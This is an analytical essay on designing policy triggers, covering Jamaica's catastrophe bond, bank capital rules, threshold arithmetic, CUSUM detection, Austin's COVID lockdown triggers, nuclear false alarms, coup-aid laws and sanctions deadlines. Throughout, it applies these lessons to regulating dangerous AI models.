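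Low pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone generally goes with strong winds, and aircraft can measure it by dropping instruments into the eye. But pressure is still an indirect measure of damage, because it doesn't show how much rain will fall, how large the storm is, how long it will linger or how many houses have weak roofs.

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica on 3 July 2024 as a Category 4 storm, the second-highest category. It tore off roofs, ruined crops and cut power to much of the island. The bond paid nothing because the air pressure had not fallen far enough in the boxes that Beryl crossed. Many critics objected that Jamaica had bought insurance but received no money after a hurricane.

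Hurricane Melissa struck south-west Jamaica in 2025 as a Category 5 storm. Its central pressure was about 892 millibars, compared with a normal sea-level pressure of about 1,013, and was among the lowest ever recorded for an Atlantic hurricane at landfall. This time the bond paid out in full. The World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated the physical damage at $8.8 billion, so the $150 million payout covered less than 2 percent of it.

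The pressure rule triggered a payout for the worst storm but not for Beryl, which was less extreme. The missed payout in 2024 was less of a failure than it looked, because Jamaica had bought the bond to cover rare, extreme storms and had other sources of money for lesser ones, including a regional insurance pool that paid out after Beryl. A bond that also covered storms like Beryl would have cost more every year. Anyone choosing an indicator should decide beforehand which harms it will miss, arrange other funding for those, and tell the public, so that the first missed payout doesn't look like a broken promise.

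### The case for a simple indicator

Defenders of these triggers accept some basis risk in return for an indicator that is cheap to measure, quickly available and hard to dispute, such as the air pressure in a hurricane. Investors can estimate the odds of a payout from decades of storm records, and nobody has to send assessors to value the damage after a storm. Neither Jamaica nor the investors can misstate the reading. A bond that paid for measured damage would match the harm better, but the money would come later and the parties would have more to dispute.

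Bank regulators have defended capital as a trigger on similar grounds. In American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*, Sandra Thompson of the FDIC says capital requirements can be applied to banks of every size. Patrick Parkinson of the Federal Reserve concedes that the capital triggers lag and do not prevent losses to the insurance fund, but values them as a consistent way to close failing banks promptly.

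This defence fits the pandemic bonds badly, because their trigger was hard to dispute but complicated and slow. It had at least six conditions, one of which took more than two weeks to calculate, and it depended on countries' ability to count their own cases.

Other indicators might work better for banks. *Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes replacing capital ratios with a "nonperforming asset coverage ratio", which would account for loans that have already gone bad. This ratio would probably have caught many of the failures of 2008 to 2010, but it would have done little about Silicon Valley Bank, whose problem was safe bonds that had lost value. In GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), FDIC officials warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one.

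GAO still wants Congress to add triggers based on things other than capital, such as interest-rate risk, concentrated lending and poor management. GAO reports that Congress had not done so as of February 2026. Two bank failures support GAO's case, because supervisors who had discretion over when to act were slow to do so. They began an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. Signature Bank failed the same weekend, and the FDIC took action against it only the day before it closed.

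But a trigger based on the examiners' ratings would probably have failed too. The inspector general's review shows that examiners gave Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity the highest rating in their 2019, 2020 and 2021 reports. In August 2022 they still rated its liquidity and its sensitivity to market risk as satisfactory. An indicator that relies on expert judgement will miss whatever the experts miss, so the new triggers would need to include some plain figures, such as unrealised losses as a share of capital.

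A trigger with several indicators needs a rule for combining them. A bank falls into a lower category if it misses any one of its ratios, whereas the pandemic bonds paid only if an outbreak met every condition. Adding indicators therefore makes the banking trigger more likely to fire, but it made the bonds less likely to pay. The outbreak in Congo killed more than 2,000 people there, yet the bonds did not pay because it failed to meet the requirement for deaths abroad. A rule for AI that required both a large amount of training compute and a dangerous test result would have the same weakness, since it would not cover a small but dangerous model.

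## Setting the threshold: false triggers against missed ones

After choosing an indicator, a government has to set the threshold. Lowering it causes more false triggers but fewer missed ones, so the right level depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, given what officials know at the time. C_F is the cost of a false trigger and C_M the cost of a missed one, each measured against what the right decision would have cost. A government that responds is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C_F. A government that does nothing has an expected loss of pC_M. Responding is the better choice when

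pC_M > (1 − p)C_F, or p > C_F/(C_F + C_M).

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false trigger, the threshold is a disaster probability of 1/(1 + 19), or 5 percent. Responding at exactly 5 percent is the correct choice even though 19 out of 20 responses will be false triggers. This will be hard to explain to a public that sees the false triggers but not the disaster the policy is meant to prevent.

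The harm from a missed trigger (C_M) should include only what the response would have prevented. C_M is therefore small once criminals have copied an AI model, however dangerous the model is. The harm from a false trigger (C_F) should include the damage it does to later responses. In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Harold Brown, the defence secretary, raised this problem with President Carter after three false missile warnings in two weeks. He wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead people to ignore a real one.

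Nobody knows exactly how much harm a false trigger or a missed threat would do, but a rough ratio is often enough. If one official thinks a miss is 9 times as harmful as a false trigger and another thinks it is 99 times as harmful, the first would set the threshold at a 10 percent probability that the threat is real, and the second at 1 percent. They disagree only about threats whose probability falls between those two figures.

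### How often a flag is right

The rule requires a probability, but a test usually gives only a pass or a flag. To convert that result into a probability, officials need the *base rate*, which is how common the danger is among the things they test.

Suppose that 1 AI model in 50 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe models. A flagged model therefore has only an 18 in 67 chance of being dangerous, or about 27 percent. The chance is this low despite the test's accuracy because safe models are so common that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

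A second test can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. The regulator can then choose whether to act only when both tests flag a model or whenever either one does.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught, of 20 | Safe models flagged, of 980 | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 18 (90%) | 49 | 27% |
| Both tests must flag it | 16.2 (81%) | 2.5 | 87% |
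| Either test is enough | 19.8 (99%) | 95.6 | 17% |

Whether the regulator should require flags from both tests or only one depends on how much worse a miss is than a false trigger. A model that one test flags and the other passes has about a 3.7 percent chance of being dangerous. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false trigger, that chance is below the 5 percent threshold for triggering a response, so the regulator should require both flags. If a miss is more than about 26 times as bad, one flag is enough.

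Real tests are rarely independent. Two tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may draw on the same published questions and use the same prompting method. Both could then flag a safe model that has memorised textbook answers, or miss a dangerous one that the testers don't know how to prompt. Suppose half of the 49 false flags come from a shared flaw, so the second test repeats them. It then flags about 26 safe models along with the 16 dangerous ones, and the probability that a model flagged twice is dangerous rises to only 39 percent instead of 87.

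The designers of the American missile warning system dealt with this by using sensors that rely on different physics. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars track the missile itself (Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). For AI, a regulator might combine a written examination of the model with a supervised trial in which novices use it in a laboratory.

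The base rate is a bigger problem for AI, because nobody knows it. If only 1 model in 500 is dangerous, a model flagged by the first test has a 3.5 percent chance of being dangerous, which is too low to justify a response when a missed trigger does 19 times as much harm as a false one. If 1 in 50 is dangerous, the same flag would justify a response. The base rate probably rises as models become more capable, so officials should expect to revise a threshold even if the test stays the same.

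### Waiting for more readings

Some indicators produce a series of readings, such as the number of AI-assisted break-ins reported each week. Officials can then wait for more evidence, but waiting delays the response. Statisticians call the problem of balancing evidence against delay *quickest change detection*.

A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Each week, an analyst compares how likely the new reading would be if the danger had begun with how likely it would be if nothing had changed. The logarithm of that ratio goes into a running total, which restarts from zero whenever it would become negative:

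S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + log[f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n)]).

Here x_n is the reading in week n, and f₀ and f₁ are its probability densities before and after the change. The alarm goes off when S_n reaches a threshold a.

Suppose the reading normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the danger raises its average to 1. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the logarithm is simply x − ½. With a threshold of 4.6, a series of invented readings sets off the alarm in week 8:

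| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Reading minus ½ | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

No single reading is above 2, so a rule that required one would not have triggered. CUSUM detects the change because it adds up small pieces of evidence across readings.

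The statistician Gary Lorden showed in 1971 how to choose the threshold. He required an average of at least γ weeks before a false alarm, then looked for the method with the shortest worst-case delay. He needed a standard like this because no method is fastest for every possible date of change, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), setting the threshold a to log γ meets the false-alarm requirement. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) adds that, as false alarms become very rare, no other method does better by Lorden's standard.

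The delay is then roughly log γ divided by the total's average weekly gain after the change. In this example that gain averages ½ per week, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds log 10 ÷ ½, or about 4.6 weeks, to the delay. The delay is about 9 weeks with one false alarm every 100 weeks, about 14 with one every 1,000 weeks (19 years), and about 18 with one every 10,000 weeks. Accepting a longer delay to get fewer false alarms makes sense for a threat that builds up over years, but is a terrible choice when the damage is done in a fortnight.

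A better indicator helps more than a well-chosen threshold, because the evidence gained each week grows with the square of the shift in the reading. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays the trigger by only 1.2 weeks if the danger moves the reading by two standard deviations instead of one, but by 18 weeks if it moves the reading by half a standard deviation.

These figures are approximations for a pessimistic case, because Lorden's measure assumes the least helpful readings before the change (*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, 2021). The larger difficulty in practice is that CUSUM needs a stable baseline. Reports of AI misuse will probably rise because more people use AI, so an analyst who treated last year's average as normal would soon get an alarm caused by growth in use. The method is also of little use for a test that a company runs once, just before releasing a model.

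### Grading the response

A government can usually choose among several responses. Each does a different amount of harm if it proves unnecessary, so each needs its own threshold. Suppose that needless extra testing of a model does 1 unit of harm, needlessly withdrawing the model does 50, and failing to take the appropriate step against a dangerous model does 150. The regulator should order the testing when the probability of danger exceeds 0.7 percent and the withdrawal when it exceeds 25 percent. Similarly, under Bangladesh's flood plan, an uncertain forecast triggered funding for phone calls and a firmer one triggered funding for cash transfers. The steps also need to be far enough apart for people to react between them. One of the problems with China's stock-market circuit breaker in 2016 was that its steps were too close together.

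A trigger also needs a rule for ending the response. If restrictions begin and end at 80 cases, a count that drifts between 79 and 81 will switch them on and off every few days. Designers can avoid this by setting a lower threshold for ending the response, adding a further condition for ending it, or requiring it to last for a minimum time. These measures all prolong the response to a false trigger, so they suit responses that are more expensive to restart than to continue.

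### Austin's hospital triggers

Austin, Texas, used graded triggers during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*, whose modelling informed the city's first stay-at-home order, had projected that a two-week delay would bring the peak in hospital needs forward by four weeks and leave too few intensive care beds.

*Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) calculated, at the request of local leaders, when a city should order people to stay at home again. The researchers capped the probability of running out of hospital beds at 1 percent, rather than assigning a value to the harm from a missed trigger. Across 300 simulated epidemics, they looked for the trigger that met this limit with the fewest days of lockdown. They used the seven-day average of new COVID-19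 hospital admissions as their indicator because confirmed cases depended too much on how many people could get a test, and deaths came too late.

Lockdown would begin when average hospital admissions passed 80 a day before 30 September 2020, or 215 a day after that. The later trigger was higher because, in the model, enough people would have recovered from the virus by autumn for another wave to subside without a lockdown. A lockdown would end once the average fell below the trigger and COVID-19 patients occupied less than 60 percent of the 3,240 surge beds. The second condition would keep the city from reopening while its wards were still full.

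The plan was expected to require 135 days of lockdown up to September 2021. A trigger of 50 admissions would also have protected the hospitals but added more than 150 days to that total. With no further lockdown, patients would have exceeded the city's hospital capacity by 80 percent.

The thresholds were reliable only if their assumptions held. Duque and colleagues assumed that precautions would cut transmission to vulnerable people by 95 percent. At 80 percent, the first trigger fell from 80 admissions to 30, and the expected lockdown grew to 346 days. The plan's aim mattered just as much. The 135-day plan implied about 2,900 deaths, compared with 81 under a continuous 555-day lockdown, because it was designed to keep hospitals working, not to minimise deaths.

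Austin adopted a staged version in May 2020, with intermediate steps such as closing indoor dining. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) compared several sets of triggers in simulations of the city from October 2020 to September 2021, assuming 331 intensive care beds for COVID-19 patients.

| Rule | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
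|---|---|---|
| Four stages, based on admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, based on admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| France's thresholds, based on the share of intensive care beds in use | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard researchers' thresholds, based on new cases | 42 | 0% |

The intermediate stages avoided 51 days of the strictest measures but raised the risk by one percentage point. People would also have spent much of the winter under moderate restrictions, and the calculation assumed that a day in each stage is ten times as burdensome as a day in the stage below. France's thresholds led to more days of the strictest measures and a higher risk than the four-stage rule. Intensive care beds fill up after admissions rise, so a rule based on bed occupancy tends to start a lockdown late, and the lockdown then has to last longer.

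In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues recalculated the triggers and found that the city should tighten restrictions sooner. City leaders waited until admissions began to rise before announcing the change, because they didn't want to undermine public trust, but they still left time to explain it.

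The city entered the strictest stage on 23 December. The number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021, and the city relaxed its restrictions on 9 February and again on 13 March. With the original triggers it would probably have acted later and run out of beds.

By 22 March 2021, Austin's county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in Houston's county. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the triggers, because the places differed in many other ways and Austin's mayor co-wrote the paper. The close call in January is better evidence that the threshold was about right, though the same threshold could have looked reckless in a slightly worse winter.

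Duque and colleagues wanted their triggers to guide policy without dictating it. For example, an outbreak in one nursing home could push hospital admissions past the threshold even if the virus was not spreading more widely. City leaders could then reasonably delay a lockdown if they had evidence that the outbreak was local.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear warning is the extreme case because either mistake could be catastrophic. A launch in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war. A government that failed to recognise a real attack could lose its leaders and many of its weapons before it responded. Officials would have had about 30 minutes if the missiles came from Soviet territory, and less if they came from submarines.

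Real attacks are also far rarer than false alarms. From January 1979 to June 1980, American duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about signals and changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats, according to Hart and Goldwater. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior commanders. None led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

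Four false alarms in 18 months is a rate of about 267 a century. If, pessimistically, a real attack came once a century, an alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference would be real less than 0.4 percent of the time. By the cost rule, launching on such an alarm would make sense only if a miss were more than 267 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

One of the four came on 9 November 1979, when data simulating a Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. The data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force history page *November 9, 1979*. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD launched ten fighters and that the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The alarm ended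 because the satellites and radars showed no missiles. NORAD's commander told the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators had never reproduced the exact fault (Hartinger, 1980).

The false alarm of 3 June 1980 shows how differently the United States treated precautions and retaliation. A faulty computer component made the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, show 2 missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Brown told Carter that the command took this step even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because aircraft on the ground are easy to destroy and crews can switch the engines off. The officers could see that the sensors had detected nothing, and they ended the alert after 33 minutes.

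Even a precaution may be hard to reverse if an opponent is watching. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert, go on alert themselves and set off a chain reaction. An official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles to a bunker near Moscow commanded by Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. He treated the alarm as false because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana.

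According to Chatham House, a confirmed warning could have led to a preliminary command making Soviet forces ready to receive a launch order, a more modest danger than the nuclear war Petrov is often said to have prevented. He had no authority to launch anything, and more senior officers would still have had to assess the alarm. But preparing thousands of weapons during one of the tensest years of the Cold War would itself have been dangerous.

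In each of these cases, people used knowledge that the alarm did not include. The Americans compared their screens with the sensors. Petrov knew that the system was new and had an idea of what a real attack would look like, so in effect he supplied the base rate. But the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more aggressively in 1979 or 1980 if the alarms had coincided with a political crisis or Soviet missile tests. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) argues that a false warning can set off the same sequence of events as a real attack, and that people who have only minutes to tell the difference are more likely to get it wrong.

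### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in the 1980s, partly because it feared that an American strike could kill its leaders before they ordered retaliation. The journalist David Hoffman, cited in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, describes three conditions for its use. The leadership had to have given permission in advance, seismic sensors had to show nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and all communications with the leadership had to have failed. Officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

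Perimeter was therefore less automatic than its nickname, the Dead Hand, suggests. It also required confirmed harm, not just a warning, so sunlight reflecting off clouds could not have set it off. It may have made a mistaken launch less likely, since leaders who expect their forces to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain alarm.

The system was dangerous because its conditions were not fully independent. A large accidental explosion near Moscow might have shaken the ground and cut communications at the same time. If the leaders had already given permission during a crisis, only the officers in the bunker could then have stopped a launch. RAND, an American research organisation, treats the system wrongly indicating an attack as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war.

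### Reversible and irreversible responses

A government can act on weak evidence when it can undo the response, because a false trigger then does no harm beyond the interruption. An irreversible response needs a much higher probability that the trigger is correct, evidence from sources that do not share the same flaws, and a person with the time and authority to refuse. There is also more reason to wait before an irreversible step, since information that arrives afterwards comes too late to use.

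An AI regulator could apply both standards to the same model. Suppose it can suspend the model for three weeks or order the company to delete every copy, and that a miss does 19 times as much harm as a needless suspension but only as much as a needless deletion. The threshold is then 5 percent for suspension and 50 percent for deletion. With the tests described earlier, the probability after one flag is 27 percent, so the regulator suspends the model and runs a second test. If the model passes, the probability falls to 3.7 percent and the suspension ends. If the second test also flags the model and the two tests are independent, the probability is 87 percent and deletion is justified. If the tests share the flaw described earlier, the probability is only 39 percent, and the regulator should extend the suspension while it finds a better test.

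## Naming who declares that the condition is met

A threshold has no effect until somebody declares that the indicator has passed it. If that declaration makes the response mandatory, an official who doesn't want the response has a strong reason not to declare it. Officials then use their political discretion to decide whether the condition has been met instead of to choose the response. American laws that cut off aid to foreign governments or impose sanctions on them show this most clearly.

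### The American coup law

Since the 1980s Congress has banned aid after coups in its yearly spending acts, formerly under section 508 and now under section 7008. The ban applies to a government whose "duly elected head of government is deposed by military coup d'etat or decree", or by a coup in which the army plays a decisive role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), the law sets no deadline or format for the finding that a coup has occurred and does not define "duly elected". Once officials apply the ban, they can lift it only when the secretary of state reports that a democratically elected government has taken office.

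Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, on 3 July 2013. State Department lawyers spent about three weeks reviewing the law that bans aid after a coup, and the department then announced that it would not decide whether one had taken place. Wittes (2013), in *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday*, reprints the briefing at which the department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, argued that the law did not require a formal determination and that making one was not in the national interest. When reporters pressed her, she replied, "We have determined we're not going to make a determination". The Pentagon held back four F-16 fighters, but that was a separate decision that it could reverse at any time. From the 2014 budget onwards, Congress made money available for Egypt despite the ban.

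Officials have found other ways around the law, as the Congressional Research Service records:

| Case | What happened | How officials avoided the law |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras, 2009 | Soldiers arrested the president and forced him into exile | They called it a coup but not a "military coup", partly because the legislature and courts had endorsed it |
| Niger, 2010 | The army ousted the president | They noted that he had extended his own rule, which suggested he was no longer duly elected |
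| Burkina Faso, 2014 | Commanders pressed the president to step down during protests | They called it a popular uprising |
| Zimbabwe, 2017 | The army seized key sites and pressed the president to resign | They did not call it a coup, and had earlier questioned his re-election |
| Chad, 2021 | A military council took over after the president died in battle, bypassing his constitutional successor | They did not call it a coup |

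Some of these readings are defensible. Nobody deposed Chad's president, for example, so the law's wording fits that case badly. The United States suspended aid to Honduras and Niger without invoking the law, so officials could restart some programmes when they chose.

Niger had another coup on 26 July 2023, when the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum. The United States paused nearly $200 million of aid on 5 August (State Department statement, via allAfrica), but it did not find that a coup had occurred until 10 October, 76 days after Bazoum was detained. Officials said they had first exhausted every way of restoring the constitutional order, according to *U.S. declares ouster of Niger's president a coup* (Los Angeles Times, 2023). Writing during the delay, Harrison (2023) thought the State Department was keeping its options open in case the coup collapsed (*Impacts of Section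 7008, the 'Coup Restriction', on U.S. Policy in Niger*). The department had allowed a similar grace period of 26 days in Burkina Faso in 2022. The United States also had about 1,100 troops in Niger and had spent more than $100 million on a base there.

The delay in declaring a coup in Niger weakened the law less than the failure to declare one in Egypt, because much of the aid to Niger had stopped within ten days. But officials chose to stop that aid, and they could have done so without any trigger.

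### Leaving the finding to other governments

The African Union has a similar rule, but a different body decides when it applies. Article 30 of the Union's founding treaty bars governments that come to power unconstitutionally from taking part in its activities. The Lomé Declaration of 2000, the protocol that set up the Union's Peace and Security Council, and the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance all support the rule. The 15-state council decides whether a government came to power unconstitutionally and imposes the suspension. Its members usually have less to lose from suspending a country than the United States had in Egypt or Niger.

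The African Union Peace and Security Council has used this power often. The Institute for Security Studies' *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions?* (2026) describes the council as consistently suspending offenders during the 2019 to 2025 wave of coups in Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon, Guinea, Sudan, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. In Madagascar, in October 2025, an elite army unit sided with protesters, the president fled, and the constitutional court transferred his powers to a colonel. The council suspended the country despite the court's approval, whereas American officials had cited a similar endorsement as a reason not to apply their law to Honduras. The council also suspended Guinea-Bissau after soldiers seized power there on 26 November 2025.

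The African Union has not been entirely consistent about suspending members, however. It did not suspend Zimbabwe in 2017 or Chad in 2021, although it sent a fact-finding mission to Chad.

The council has been more lenient in deciding when to end a suspension. Article 25(4) of the charter bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that restore democracy. Gabon's coup leader stood anyway and won in April 2025, as did Guinea's in December, and the council readmitted both countries. Of the two, only Guinea had signed up to the charter. The head of the Union's executive told the council that Guinea had effectively returned to constitutional order, according to the African Union's *AUC Chairperson informed AU Peace and Security Council members* (2026). Gabon then won a seat on the council in February 2026, which the Institute for Security Studies' *Repositioning the AU PSC* (2026) describes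 as an apparent violation of the council's membership rules. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* blames the lack of a stable standard for what counts as restoring order. A soldier planning a coup could reasonably conclude that the penalty is a suspension of two to four years, followed by recognition if he wins an election he organises.

In February 2026, six countries were still in transition after coups, according to Amani Africa's *Informal Consultation with Member States in Political Transition* (2026): Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Mali, Niger and Sudan.

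### Whether such clauses deter coups

Coups that never happened leave no record, so the number of suspended countries, eight, can't establish whether the rule deters anybody. Researchers therefore compare countries that belong to organisations with such clauses and countries that don't. A statistical analysis of 40 regional organisations, published in 2015, found that these clauses helped prevent both coups and slower erosions of democracy. The proposed explanation is that members that trade heavily with each other have more reason to defend each other's institutions, and a country under threat has more to lose from sanctions.

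This evidence is limited because governments choose whether to adopt a democracy clause, and those that do may already be less prone to coups. The work also predates the recent wave of coups in Africa, so it cannot show whether the effect has lasted. Cottiero and Haggard (2022), in *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, point out that autocratic members dominate many regional organisations and use them to hold off democratic challengers. A council of such governments may punish a military coup but ignore a president who cancels an election. There is even less evidence on the American law, and the Congressional Research Service still lists its effect on coups, and how to measure it, as open questions.

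### Pakistan's yearly certificate

Aid to Egypt continued because the US government made no declaration, but under an earlier law on Pakistan, aid would have stopped without one. The Pressler Amendment, adopted in 1985, banned most economic and military aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000).

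Presidents kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device, as Bush (1989) did on 5 October in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*. American officials later acknowledged that they had known Pakistan had probably crossed some of the red lines that earlier administrations had drawn. The word "possess" in the Pressler amendment gave presidents some room, because a country can own all the parts of a bomb without having assembled one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* even argues that the amendment favoured continued aid.

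In October 1990 Bush could no longer certify, and the ban took effect. Five years later, the amendment's sponsor told the Senate that 28 F-16 fighters ordered by Pakistan were still undelivered (Pressler 1995). By 1990 Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, where Pakistan had been helping the United States arm their opponents, so Washington had less reason to protect the relationship. The timing is what one would expect if politics decided the certificates, but it does not prove this, because Pakistan's programme had also advanced.

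Unlike the coup law, though, the amendment let officials stop the aid without making a public accusation, because they could leave the certification unsigned instead of saying that Pakistan had a bomb.

### What deadlines do

Congress's 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons, as printed in the U.S. Code, gives the president 60 days to decide whether a foreign government has used such weapons. The 60 days start when the executive branch receives persuasive information that the government may have used them. If so, the president must impose a first round of sanctions "forthwith". A second round follows unless the president certifies within three months that the government has stopped, has given reliable assurances and will allow inspections.

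The best-known case began on 4 March 2018, when a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The table compares it with the case of Sudan, which the United States accused in 2025 of using chemical weapons in 2024. The Russian dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russia, the Skripal Poisoning, and U.S. Sanctions* (2019), and the Sudanese dates from the State Department's *Determinations Regarding Use of Chemical Weapons by Sudan* (2025) and Baker McKenzie's *Additional Sanctions on Sudan* (2026).

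| Step | Time allowed | Russia | Sudan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 60 days from persuasive information | 6 August 2018, 155 days after the attack | 24 April 2025, for use in 2024 |
| First sanctions | "Forthwith" | 21 days after the finding | 64 days after the finding |
| Second round | 3 months from the finding, unless the president certifies | Announced after 12 months | Imposed after 14 months |

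Officials missed the deadline for the second round by about nine months in one case and eleven in the other. After a North Korean nerve-agent killing in 2017, the three-month mark passed with neither a certification nor a second round, according to Covington (2018). The executive branch also influences when the 60-day limit starts to run, because it judges when the information became persuasive.

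Yet the deadlines had some use, because lawmakers could point to a specific date that officials had missed. On 15 March 2018, Ed Royce, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, requested a report on the Skripal attack, which the law required within 60 days. On 26 July he wrote to the president that the report was overdue and demanded it by 9 August (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Royce Formally Requests Administration Comply with Chemical and Biological Weapons*, 2018). The finding came three days before that new date. The second round of sanctions also followed within days of a letter from senior members of both parties, which Akin Gump's *Second Round of U.S. Sanctions on Russia* presents as part of growing pressure from Congress. The coup law set no deadline, so lawmakers could not complain that a finding on Egypt was overdue.

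The chemical weapons law also lets the president waive sanctions for national security reasons. Officials have less need to deny the facts when they can openly soften the consequences. The State Department waived the ban on foreign aid to Sudan in the same notice that imposed it, and softened the controls on arms and technology. This weakened the response, but the government still put its finding on record.

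### Ways to get an honest finding

A legislature that expects evasion could give the finding to an independent technical body. In April 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed Britain's identification of the Skripal poison, almost four months before the American finding, but it left the question of who had used the poison to governments. Technical bodies are best at narrow questions such as identifying a substance, and they depend on access. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Sudan's own committee said it had found no evidence of chemical weapons, and that the United States responded by calling on Sudan to admit OPCW inspectors. The drawbacks of independence are that voters cannot remove experts who get it wrong, and that a government under pressure will try to influence which experts are appointed.

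A deadline is stronger if missing it counts as a finding that the condition is met, though this causes some false triggers. Suppose five allegations are unresolved at the deadline and three of them are true. Treating all five as proven causes two false triggers, while treating them as unproven causes three misses. Under the rule for setting thresholds, the default should therefore be to respond unless a false trigger is more than 1.5 times as bad as a miss. A default also works better when the response is to stop something. Aid to Pakistan ended when nobody signed the required certification, whereas the second round of chemical weapons sanctions still needed officials to choose and draft the measures, which they did slowly. Responding by default also weakens legitimacy, because the accused government can fairly object that nobody has found it guilty.

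An agreement could instead let any single party declare a breach, as in the Iran snapback. The declaration can then be made quickly, and a reluctant majority cannot block it. But a party may use this right for its own reasons, and the others may doubt the declaration or refuse to recognise it.

The last option is to tie the response to a published number, as American bank regulators do with capital. This leaves officials little to interpret, but the number can misrepresent the underlying condition. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, reported healthy capital ratios shortly before it failed. Many political conditions also can't be measured with a number, such as whether Niger's president in 2010 was still "duly elected".

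For AI, a legislature could combine several of these. Companies now largely judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. A minister given that job would also be tempted to avoid an awkward answer, and could keep ordering more tests to put off finding a popular model dangerous and having to restrict it. A better rule might require an independent laboratory to publish its results by a fixed date, with temporary restrictions on the model if it did not. The company would then gain nothing by refusing to let the laboratory test the model, though a laboratory short of staff would cause false triggers. The minister could still lift the restrictions, but only by signing a public statement of the reasons.

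### The case for political discretion

Elected officials can weigh things that a finding of fact leaves out. Harrison argues that it makes sense to leave time for diplomacy, because the full ban that follows a finding can last for years, until a democratically elected government takes office. An immediate finding in Niger would have removed one of the few things the United States could offer the generals in return for reinstating Bazoum. The offer failed, but nobody could have known that in the first week. Bush made a broader argument in 1991, when he proposed dropping the requirement to certify Pakistan. In a letter quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Keep the Pressure on Pakistan's Bomb Program*, he said the change would uphold presidential authority and promised to keep insisting that Pakistan meet the same standards.

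These are good reasons for letting officials decide on the response, but much weaker ones for letting them decide what happened. A 2013 commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations makes the same distinction. It criticises the coup law as too inflexible, because the United States might want to help a government that took power in a coup if that government was fighting al-Qaeda. But it also holds that Egypt plainly met the condition and that the administration should have asked Congress for a waiver.

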